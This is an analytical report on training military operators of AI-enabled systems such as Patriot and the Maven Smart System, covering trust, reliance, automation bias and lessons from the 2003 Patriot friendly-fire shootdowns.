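# Training Military Operators of AI-Enabled and Continually Learning Systems: Skills, Trust and Reliance

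## What operators of AI-enabled systems do, and the terms used to describe their reliance

Operators of AI-enabled military systems are the people who run them, supervise them or act on their output. They range from a crew member at an air defence console to a commander who approves a strike on a target that software proposed. Some of the systems are decades old and follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives patterns from examples. Many of these are decision-support systems, which suggest identifications, priorities or courses of action that a human may accept or reject. Training has to teach operators how to use a system's output and when to set it aside. They often have to make that decision quickly and without seeing how the system produced the output.

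Most of the terms used to describe operators' reliance predate machine learning. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that much of the research on trust between people and machines concerns automated systems and older rule-based software, and notably less of it concerns AI.

### Three jobs

Air defence crews have long supervised a weapon that can do most of its work alone. The US Army first fielded its Patriot system in 1984. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), its main parts are a radar, an engagement control station, launchers and missiles. The control station is a truck-mounted shelter where a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist work. They watch tracks, the radar's running record of each flying object. Each track must be identified as friend, unknown or hostile, based on the object's location, speed,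 electronic emissions and reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer.

How much of this the crew leaves to the machine depends on the mode, as *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains. The crew can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software also ranks the threats, and a human orders each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets preset parameters unless a human halts it. An inattentive crew may therefore fail to order a needed shot in semi-automatic mode or fail to stop a mistaken one in automatic mode.

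A tactical control officer told White, in *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, that crews have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide. They may have even less against ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot, and he considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a human to take part in each step. The crew's role is instead supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when needed. One Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." It demands vigilance over long quiet periods and a current picture of everything in the surrounding airspace, and Hawley thinks people are very poor at both.

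Targeting staff, by contrast, decide whether to act on what the software suggests. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System. All US combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American operations) now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows its development in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven collects data from satellites and other sensors, and image-recognition algorithms highlight objects for intelligence analysts to review. Staff then identify and locate the possible targets, filter out those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest and match them to firing units. A request goes up the chain of command for approval. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the software passes the fire orders to the artillery once a human approves.

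An analyst in this chain sees an image that already has marks on it, and the approving commander sees a request that several people and algorithms have already shaped. The central concern in *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, is that the software structures the choice before the human sees it, and that its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. An analyst who reviews ten highlighted vehicles may never look at an eleventh that the algorithm missed.

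Militaries are deliberately shortening the time operators have to make decisions. The head of the agency that runs the Maven imagery program said that one targeting cell cut its time from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of about 20 people, the size of the 18th Airborne's, made all thousand, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's attention. Nobody has shown how good decisions made at that rate would be.

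Directing uncrewed vehicles is the least settled of these jobs, and most public descriptions are of plans. Konaev and colleagues describe an Army concept in which soldiers drive the lead truck of a supply convoy and uncrewed trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, estimated that it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. The soldier in front sees the road and the state of the followers, and decides when to stop, reroute or take over. To make those decisions, the soldier has to know in advance what a truck will do when it meets an obstacle. The Air Force's Skyborg programme was meant to use the same arrangement in the air, with cheap autonomous drones flying ahead of a piloted fighter. The pilot would have to work out what had gone wrong with a drone while still flying the fighter, whereas a convoy can usually halt while someone finds the problem.

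### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. People often rely on systems they trust, and Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review, that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But trust does not always determine reliance. A Patriot officer who seriously doubts a track's label may act on it anyway because 30 seconds is too little time to do anything else. A commander with great confidence in Maven may still order a second look because the rules require one.

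Konaev and colleagues report that researchers measure trust with questionnaires, by recording brain activity or facial expressions, or by observing whether people take a system's advice. The last method measures reliance, even when researchers call it trust.

Lee and See point out that reliance is also a matter of degree. A Patriot crew, for example, can rely on the software to identify tracks but make the firing decision itself.

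The examples in the following table are illustrations, not incidents.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expecting a system to help one reach a goal under uncertainty | An analyst expects the software to pick out missile launchers correctly |
| Reliance | Acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it | The analyst forwards its detections without opening the images |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand | The analyst expects good detections under clear skies and poor ones through cloud |
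| Over-reliance | Relying on a system more than its reliability warrants | A crew leaves a missile battery in automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft |
| Under-reliance | Relying on a system less than its reliability warrants | A convoy leader takes manual control at every bend, though the trucks handle bends well |
| Automation bias | Letting a system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information | An officer reads the label "launcher" and ignores a second image that shows a fuel truck |
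| Complacency | Checking an automated function too rarely because it usually works | After a month without errors, a crew member stops comparing labels with reports from headquarters |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is as good as the alternative or better | A commander refuses a route from the planning software and accepts the same route from a staff officer |
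| Commission error | Following a system's wrong advice | An officer authorises fire on a friendly aircraft that the software labelled hostile |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the system gave no alert | A crew misses an incoming drone that the software never flagged |

Other writers define these terms differently. Parasuraman and Riley, in a review that much later work builds on, use "misuse" for over-reliance, and "disuse" is the usual name for rejecting what automation can do. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" for over-reliance in general. The narrower meaning in the table is more useful for training because it names a habit that an instructor can watch for. *A Framework of Automation Use*, an Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

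A commission error does not by itself prove over-reliance. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly in 90 cases out of 100 and an analyst working alone manages 80. If the analyst cannot tell the good outputs from the bad, and all mistakes are equally serious, the best policy is to follow the software every time, which produces ten commission errors. Overriding it at random in a fifth of the cases would reduce the number correct to about 88. To beat 90, the analyst has to recognise the cases in which the software is likely to be wrong. A course that makes analysts warier without teaching them to recognise those cases could therefore make them less accurate.

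### Why learned systems are hard to predict

Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, distinguishes two approaches to AI. In an expert system, programmers write rules that the software applies. In machine learning, the software finds patterns in data and stores what it learns as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Patriot is an expert system, so a trainee can in principle learn why it gives a certain label to a track with a certain speed and no reply to the query. The trainee can use that knowledge to build a mental model, a working picture of what the system does well, does badly and will do next.

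Rule-based systems can also be unreliable and hard to understand. Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley and others judged the mode too "brittle" for the crowded lower airspace where Patriot works, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Rules are also opaque to a crew that never learns them, although someone can still find the relevant rule after an error.

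That may be impossible with a learned system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that a small change in the input can produce a substantially different output, and that with complex systems it is hard to reconstruct afterwards how they reached a recommendation (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). So an operator who has seen the system get one image right has less reason than it seems to expect it to get a similar image right.

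The errors also look like correct output. A program that classifies images usually attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that it can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Konaev and colleagues cite an algorithm that mistook a picture of a turtle for a gun after researchers altered pixels in ways people could not see. The researchers were trying to fool the algorithm, but an enemy would have good reason to do the same.

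Performance also drops when the input differs from the training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples include a classifier trained on European or winter scenes that has to find tanks in a desert, and one trained on sharp images that receives only blurred ones in combat. They add that tools to detect such failures automatically, or to warn operators when errors are more likely, generally do not exist yet. For now, operators have to notice conditions such as snow themselves and know that these can affect performance.

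### Four ways a system changes after fielding

A trainee's mental model can go out of date for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An algorithm can become less accurate when conditions change, even if its software does not. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne noticed an algorithm in Maven did worse as the weather shifted, and that operators there deliberately switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They appropriately relied less on algorithms that had become less reliable, so "algorithm aversion" would be the wrong term for what they did. The software gives no indication of this kind of change, so only an attentive user or ongoing testing will catch it.

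Developers may also replace or retrain the software at intervals. The 18th Airborne worked with its contractors in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with exercises. Patriot also changes this way, but far more slowly, through a series of upgrades that began in 1988. Mayer expects that uploading new software will "retrain" a whole swarm of small drones with a few keystrokes. Although instructors can plan around the date of an update, the new version may be better on average but worse at something the operator had learned to depend on.

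In field learning, a system adjusts itself based on what it encounters in use, without a software release or a date to mark the change. Two units that began with identical software could therefore end up with different systems. According to Konaev and colleagues, the Pentagon wants machines that adapt to their surroundings and apply what they have learned to new situations. Clear public examples of fielded military systems that learn this way are hard to find.

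Finally, a system may gain a memory or a new source of data while its model stays the same. Maven changes this way constantly. Decision-support systems like it keep a store of information that updates in near real time, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list taking in new data streams during operations among the defining functions of such systems. Defense One reports that the Pentagon is now adding force readiness, supply chain and budget data. The same question can therefore produce different recommendations on Monday and Thursday, even if the model has not been updated.

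Public sources show Maven changing through its surroundings, updates and new data, and Patriot changing through updates. The term "continually learning system" covers both frequent retraining and learning in use, but for fielded systems the evidence supports only frequent retraining. The components are also getting harder to predict. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Maven ran Anthropic's large language model Claude during the 2026 war with Iran and helped to generate and prioritise targets. The Pentagon's AI chief says the department will adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data. This makes what an operator must know depend on when private companies release their models.

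### What would show that training works

Evidence about training should show whether it changes reliance, meaning whether people accept good output and reject bad output more accurately than they would have without the course. Laboratory experiments can test this directly if they compare trained with untrained people and record what both groups do. So can experiments on soldiers and cadets, who are closer to the real operators. Surveys mostly measure trust, so their value depends on whether trust predicts behaviour.

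Accident investigations can show what a crew did not know, but not whether a better training course would have changed the outcome. Task analyses break a job into the skills it requires, which helps in deciding what a course should contain, and theory gives reasons to expect that the course will or will not work. Studies of system updates test whether people adjust to the changes. Field observation shows how units behave when no experimenter has set the task, usually without an untrained group for comparison. Official rules and courses show what armed forces require and teach, but not what operators then do.

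## How over-reliance and under-reliance arise

Operators can rely on a system too much or too little because they misjudge it, because they lack attention or time, or because they must follow rules that other people wrote. A course can correct a misjudgement but can do much less about a deadline, so instructors need to know which of these caused a given mistake.

### From beliefs to reliance

In Lee and See's account, an operator picks up information about a system and forms beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust, workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the system and the operator's self-confidence together influence whether the operator intends to rely on it. Circumstances can still prevent the operator from acting on that intention, for example when there is no time to switch the system on.

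An operator's trust can rest on beliefs about what the system has done so far, how it works, or what its designers built it for. A Patriot trainee can study all three. An analyst with a new image classifier can learn little about how it works and has not yet seen it perform, so the analyst's early trust rests mostly on what the briefing said about its purpose. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators began with high trust in an automated system based only on a description of its purpose. An instructor's first description of a system may therefore set a level of trust that later experience has to correct.

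Under-reliance can also come from overrating oneself. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation tend to choose manual control. In one study that Lee and See reviewed, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. Trainees therefore need feedback on their own accuracy as well as the system's.

### When to follow the system

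Suppose an analyst and a classifier each judge from an image whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The classifier's accuracy is a and the analyst's is h. Assume that launchers and other vehicles are equally common, that each judge is as accurate on launchers as on other vehicles, and that their errors are independent, so the analyst is equally likely to err whether the classifier is right or wrong.

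They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The classifier is right and the analyst wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, the probability that the classifier is right is therefore:

a(1 − h) ÷ (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

Suppose that in clear weather the classifier is 90 percent accurate and the analyst is 80 percent accurate. When they disagree, the formula gives a 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69 percent, chance that the classifier is right, so the analyst should defer to it. If poor visibility cuts the classifier's accuracy to 70 percent while the analyst's stays at 80 percent, that chance falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or 37 percent, and the analyst should overrule it.

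The table shows what this means for an analyst who sees equal numbers of clear and poor images.

| Policy | Correct per 100 clear images | Correct per 100 poor images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the classifier | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Always follow one's own judgement | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Follow the classifier in clear weather and oneself in poor visibility | 90 | 80 | 85 |

Over the whole set, the classifier and the analyst are each right 80 percent of the time. Someone who knew only these averages would have no reason to prefer either, and would miss the five extra correct answers. Trust has to match the system's accuracy in the current conditions. Lee and See call this temporal specificity when trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations, and functional specificity when it distinguishes between functions or modes.

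In experiments with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But in an experiment using reconnaissance photographs, Duan and colleagues found that people may carry trust learned with one AI over to later systems, though they rarely carry it from one human teammate to another. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) includes Duan's experiment in a review of 35 studies.

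The formula's assumptions matter in practice. Fog also affects people, and if the analyst's accuracy falls to 60 percent while the classifier's falls to 70, the classifier is right in 61 percent of disagreements and the analyst should follow it after all. The choice depends on which of the two is more accurate in the fog, regardless of how much accuracy each has lost. The less likely answer may also be the safer one to act on if one mistake would do much more harm than the other.

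The proportion of launchers matters too. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a 90 percent accurate classifier will flag 90 launchers and 90 other vehicles, so half its alerts will be false. If an analyst who is 80 percent accurate disputes one of those alerts, the chance that the classifier is right is only 20 percent, compared with 69 percent when half the vehicles are launchers.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the thing it detects is. A crew that has chased many false alerts may start to ignore them all. Ignoring them is under-reliance if missing a launcher would be far worse than spending the time to look, even if the crew has estimated the false alarm rate correctly.

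The assumption most likely to fail is that the analyst and the classifier err independently. In the clear-weather example, when they agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. Their agreement would be much less informative if a decoy fooled both, or if the analyst saw the classifier's answer first. Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to side with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's answer first improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy but also made wrong advice more influential. A Maven analyst also sees the AI's answer first, because the image opens with marks already on it.

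### What ordinary practice teaches

Operators learn a system's accuracy partly by using it, but ordinary use gives them few examples of rare failures. If a system fails at random in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is 1 − 0.99^n. A trainee therefore has about a 39 percent chance of seeing a failure in 50 cases, and needs about 300 cases to raise that chance to 95 percent.

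Trainees also learn little about how often the system fails from fifty cases without a failure. If the system failed three times as often, more than one trainee in five would still see no failures. Real failures also often cluster. If a classifier fails mainly in snow, a summer course could run thousands of cases without a failure.

Most trainees would thus finish the 50 cases without ever having benefited from a check. They could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, which leads to over-reliance. This belief is also hard to correct. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur.

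Operators may also respond to a reliable system by taking more risks. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, call this behavioural adaptation and take their examples from road safety, where drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. They acknowledge that later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less simple than first thought. Their article is expert opinion, and two of its three authors were serving officers. In an uncrewed convoy, a leader whose trucks had always stopped in time might similarly shorten the gaps between them. The trucks would be as reliable as before, but a late stop would now cause a collision.

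### Why one early failure can last

The same system can have the opposite effect on a few trainees. With a 1 percent failure rate, about five in every hundred trainees will see a failure within their first five cases. At that point, at least 20 percent of the cases they have seen will have been failures.

According to Lee and See, early experience with automation has a lasting effect on trust. When automation starts unreliable and then improves, trust and reliance stay lower than its new reliability warrants. Trust declines less when reliability starts high and later falls. One explanation is that people stop using a system they distrust and so never see it work. Two operators who differ only slightly in initial trust can end up with very different levels of trust, because one switches the system on and gains confidence while the other works by hand.

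How easily an operator escapes this loop depends on what the software does. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have performed. Software that marks possible targets shows its marks whether or not anyone acts on them, so a sceptical analyst could judge each image alone and then compare answers. Operators in the 18th Airborne had good reason to turn off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen, but turning software off also removes evidence about when to turn it back on.

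Romeo and Conti report that Nourani and colleagues tested how first impressions of a system affected 116 people. Participants who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Participants who knew the subject were more sensitive to the order, and a bad start could leave them with lasting distrust. A course that opens with a dramatic system failure may therefore protect novices but put experienced analysts off a useful system.

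Operators' expectations also affect how much they rely on a system. Lee and See report that operators who expect perfection may abandon a system when they find it imperfect. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant error, and people continued to use faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. An operator who knows that a classifier confuses fuel trucks with launchers, and not just that it "sometimes fails", can tell which identifications to double-check.

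Trust also takes time to adjust when a system's reliability changes. In experiments by Lee and Moray, the effect of a fault was largest at first and then faded gradually, and a mathematical model that included this delay accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. For example, if the gap between an operator's trust and the system's true reliability shrank by a third each day, about 30 percent of it would remain after three days. The operator would rely on the system too much just after it got worse and too little just after a repair.

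### Competing tasks and costly checks

Operators can also come to over-rely on a system that they know sometimes fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain this by how operators divide their attention. An operator has several tasks, some manual and one automated. The manual tasks need constant action, and neglecting them has visible results. The automation usually works, so checking it takes time but rarely finds a problem. The operator checks less and less often, and is probably looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

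The experiments that Lee and See review fit this account. People monitoring highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people whose only task was to monitor caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same results when they repeated the multitask experiment with highly experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults. In another experiment, giving the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

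A missed failure does not prove complacency, though. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that an operator who checks rarely may be sensibly balancing the effort of checking against the probability of failure. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and one output in a hundred is wrong. Finding one error then takes about 17 minutes of checking on average. That is worthwhile if the error could lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down, but perhaps not if it mislabels a parked lorry that someone else will examine anyway. An instructor who calls a crew complacent needs some standard for how often they should have checked.

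Choosing less trusting people as operators may not reduce over-reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 percent.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes and that training cannot prevent it. The bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person at the console is not automatically a safeguard. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed experiments and found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the aid's answer was hard to verify. The review linked the bias to cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. An analyst judging a single image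 can therefore still defer to a label because checking it would mean comparing several sensors and reports. Few of the reviewed studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

Workload does not fully explain over-reliance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found both omission and commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased them. The software was still very useful, because correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

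Some researchers doubt that there is a distinct automation bias. Selten and colleagues found no evidence of it in a study of 124 police officers, who tended to accept advice that matched their own judgement (confirmation bias). Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI they are reluctant to use. They also describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Professional knowledge gave considerable protection, but wrong AI suggestions still cut the most experienced group's accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

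### Why a better system can produce more bias

Improving a system's accuracy makes failures rarer and gives operators less reason to look for them. Romeo and Conti report Lyell and Coiera's point that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and so increase automation bias.

The net effect depends on how much checking declines. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors in 100 images, and an analyst checks 60 percent of its outputs and catches every error among them. On average, four errors get through. An update then halves the errors to five, but the analyst, impressed, checks only 10 percent of outputs, so an average of 4.5 errors get through. If the update had cut errors to one, fewer would have got through than before even if the analyst had stopped checking.

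According to Romeo and Conti, researchers most often measure automation bias by how often people agree with wrong recommendations. In the last example, that rate would rise from 40 to 100 percent while the number of mistakes fell from four to one. A commander deciding whether to adopt the update needs to know the number and seriousness of the mistakes. An instructor also needs the rate of agreement with wrong recommendations, because it shows what will happen if conditions change and the system starts to fail more often.

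### How explanations affect reliance

Developers often add explanations to help users spot errors, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. An explanation helps if it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. If the area highlighted for the label "launcher" is a shadow, the analyst has a reason to reject the label. Highlighting that simply covers the vehicle gives the analyst no reason to reject a wrong label, but it can still make the label look better supported.

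Vasconcelos and colleagues studied over-reliance with 731 people solving mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile, particularly on hard tasks.

Most of the other experiments in Romeo and Conti's review found less benefit, for different reasons. Vered and colleagues concluded that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust, and Romeo and Conti suggest that users may take the mere presence of an explanation as an endorsement. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased cognitive load, which made advice harder to assess. Very simple explanations can be even worse. In a study of antidepressant prescribing by Jacobs and colleagues, they were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists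 heatmaps, which colour the areas of a scan that an AI treats as important. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

Buçinca and colleagues required some of their 199 participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer, and others to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked them less because they took more effort, and rated a design lower the better they performed with it. Operators' praise for a system's explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations help them.

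### Deadlines, rank and standing procedures

A person with perfectly calibrated trust may still over-rely on a system when they have no better option. If checking a track takes 40 seconds and a Patriot crew has 30, the crew cannot finish the check, however well it knows the software's faults. If time runs out, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Not firing could be under-reliance if the software has correctly identified an incoming missile.

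Time pressure also affects judgement when some checking is possible. Cao and colleagues had 40 people make an initial assessment, see an AI's suggestion and then decide. People moved closer to the suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted their own judgement when they had more time to study the problem beforehand. The effect was weaker in spatial reasoning than in estimating quantities, so a unit cannot assume that a deadline will affect all its tasks equally.

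Direct research on how rank affects reliance is hard to find, but a chain of command could plausibly produce over-reliance. An analyst with mild doubts about a target might forward it because the commander will review it, and the commander might then approve it because an analyst has already looked. Each relies reasonably on the other, but neither checks the software's original label. Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough to prevent this. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues of 93 people selecting job candidates with an AI's help, such a reminder had no significant effect on how thoroughly participants checked the AI's recommendations. Commanders face much graver consequences, so the result may not apply to them.

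Procedures can cause the same problem. Lee and See draw on research into trust between people, which finds that rules can support trust in normal conditions but do harm when a situation departs from them. A standing order to accept the software's ranking of threats may work well on most days but badly when an enemy uses decoys. Kahn and colleagues add that automation bias becomes more likely when an organisation's policies for using a system do not match its own goals. For example, a headquarters might ask for careful identification but judge its targeting cells by decisions per hour. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers and managers introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They argue that this encourages both misuse and disuse.

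Penalties can make over-reliance the sensible choice for the individual. In the earlier example of the analyst working in poor visibility, the classifier is right in only 37 percent of disagreements. If the unit assigns a penalty of 2 to a mistaken override and 1 to a mistaken acceptance, overriding has an expected penalty of 0.37 × 2, or 0.74, while accepting has one of 0.63. The analyst therefore does better by accepting a label that is probably wrong. The unit could change that choice by punishing both mistakes equally, but not by teaching the analyst more about fog.

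## What accident investigations say about training

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had only seconds to decide whether to fire. They had learned to trust the system's software, and their superiors wanted them to fire early. US units engaged targets 11 times, destroying ballistic missiles in nine engagements and friendly aircraft in the other two, which killed three airmen. Army boards of inquiry, the Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory all examined the losses and partly blamed training.

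### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado fighter-bomber. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's, and the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a history of the Army's effort to fit the system to its users.

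Accounts differ on how much of that decision the crew made. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. This probably describes the Tornado, because the batteries involved in the second shootdown were in automatic mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, treat the friendly-fire losses as the drawback of running Patriot fully automatically. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the Tornado's crew died even though a human had to approve the shot.

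Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this arrangement failed about a week later. Radar interference created a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the target's expected position, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18.

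The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it in the rush, according to Hawley. An instructor would treat these differently. A briefing can correct ignorance, but someone who knows the rule and forgets it under pressure needs practice in that mode, at that speed. Skill at judging aircraft tracks would not have helped in either case, because in this account nobody was looking at an F/A-18 with the wrong label. (Hawley's 2007 report, written ten years earlier, does describe the aircraft itself as misclassified.)

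The crews had little chance to learn from experience how often such errors happened. SpaceNews gives official figures of about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of major combat. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of 11 engagements. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate among aircraft that crews saw was higher than one in 20,000. Even so, a crew could have watched friendly aircraft for weeks without a mistake and still have had good reason to doubt the next track that the software called a missile.

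### How crews had learned to trust the software

The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot worked largely on its own and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. SpaceNews reported this from the unclassified summary because the full report is secret. The board wanted operators to have more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Its most specific recommendation for instructors, which Hawley's 2007 report reproduces, was to use confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises."

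The board also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had followed the software in those engagements too, and were right to do so. Raytheon, which builds the system, read the report as confirming that Patriot had performed as designed. If so, the design relied on crews to catch rare errors that they had not practised catching.

Hawley's own inquiry began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Vane was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and their "unwarranted trust in automation." The second phrase comes from Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011); the 2007 report has "absolute trust" instead. The 2011 wording is more useful to trainers who aim for calibrated trust.

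Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' files, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. General Vane wanted the team to explain how air defence had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to reconstruct again what each operator had done. The team found causes in the institution, as an inquiry with that brief was likely to do.

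Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this finding never made it into the training courses or the crews' procedures. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, the prevailing attitude was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also reduced crews' training and experience after that war and often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

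The training that Patriot crews did receive consisted mainly of what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills." Units taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, as a routine to master. A drill can teach a crew which steps to take when the word "missile" appears on the screen, but not what else could make that word appear or what to check if they suspect it is wrong. The Army also tested crews on these drills, so those who passed had reason to think they were ready for combat. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

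Hawley did not put much blame on the operators, who "did what they had been trained to do." On this account, their over-reliance resulted from their training, and more hours of the same drills might have made it worse.

### Hawley's remedies and what the Army did with them

The laboratory team recommended redesigning Patriot's operation so that people make the firing decisions, and developing much more expert crews. It deliberately used the word "expertise" rather than "training", meaning the ability to reason about an unfamiliar situation from deep knowledge of the system and of tactics. Developing that ability takes time on the job and guidance from experts as well as courses. The table shows how far the Army had carried out these recommendations by 2017, mostly according to Hawley.

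| Remedy | What the Army did | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of firing | Added a "Weapon Safe" setting, in which an operator must consent to each engagement, and more oversight of firing decisions | Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades |
| Teaching crews that the system can be wrong | Put incidents like those of 2003 into courses and taught trainees to query the software's labels | Most changes were additions to the old curriculum |
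| Practice on hard cases under expert instructors | Demonstrated the method with an operational unit and let units acquire extra training equipment | Did not reorganise training around the method |
| Time to become expert | Made no substantial increase in course length | Crew members still changed jobs before they became proficient |

With Weapon Safe, making a launcher ready no longer gives permission to fire, which directly addresses the confusion that led to the F/A-18's destruction. Crews still needed new training. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that the team was mildly surprised that each design change altered how crews used the system and so gave them more to learn.

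The demonstration used a method called deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on cases that stretch their ability and get feedback on each attempt. The team built prototype lessons, supplied training equipment and brought in experienced soldiers as instructors. It wanted to learn what such training would look like, how well it would work and how crews would receive it. Hawley calls the results positive on all three counts but gives no comparison with crews who took the ordinary course. The demonstration shows that the Army could run such training, but not that the training would prevent a mistaken shot.

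Units then adopted the equipment but not the teaching method, partly because of how the Army handles test results. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it before the system's release. According to the 2007 report, no such rule covered training. The Army's independent evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training about a problem, but judged that it had no authority to make them act.

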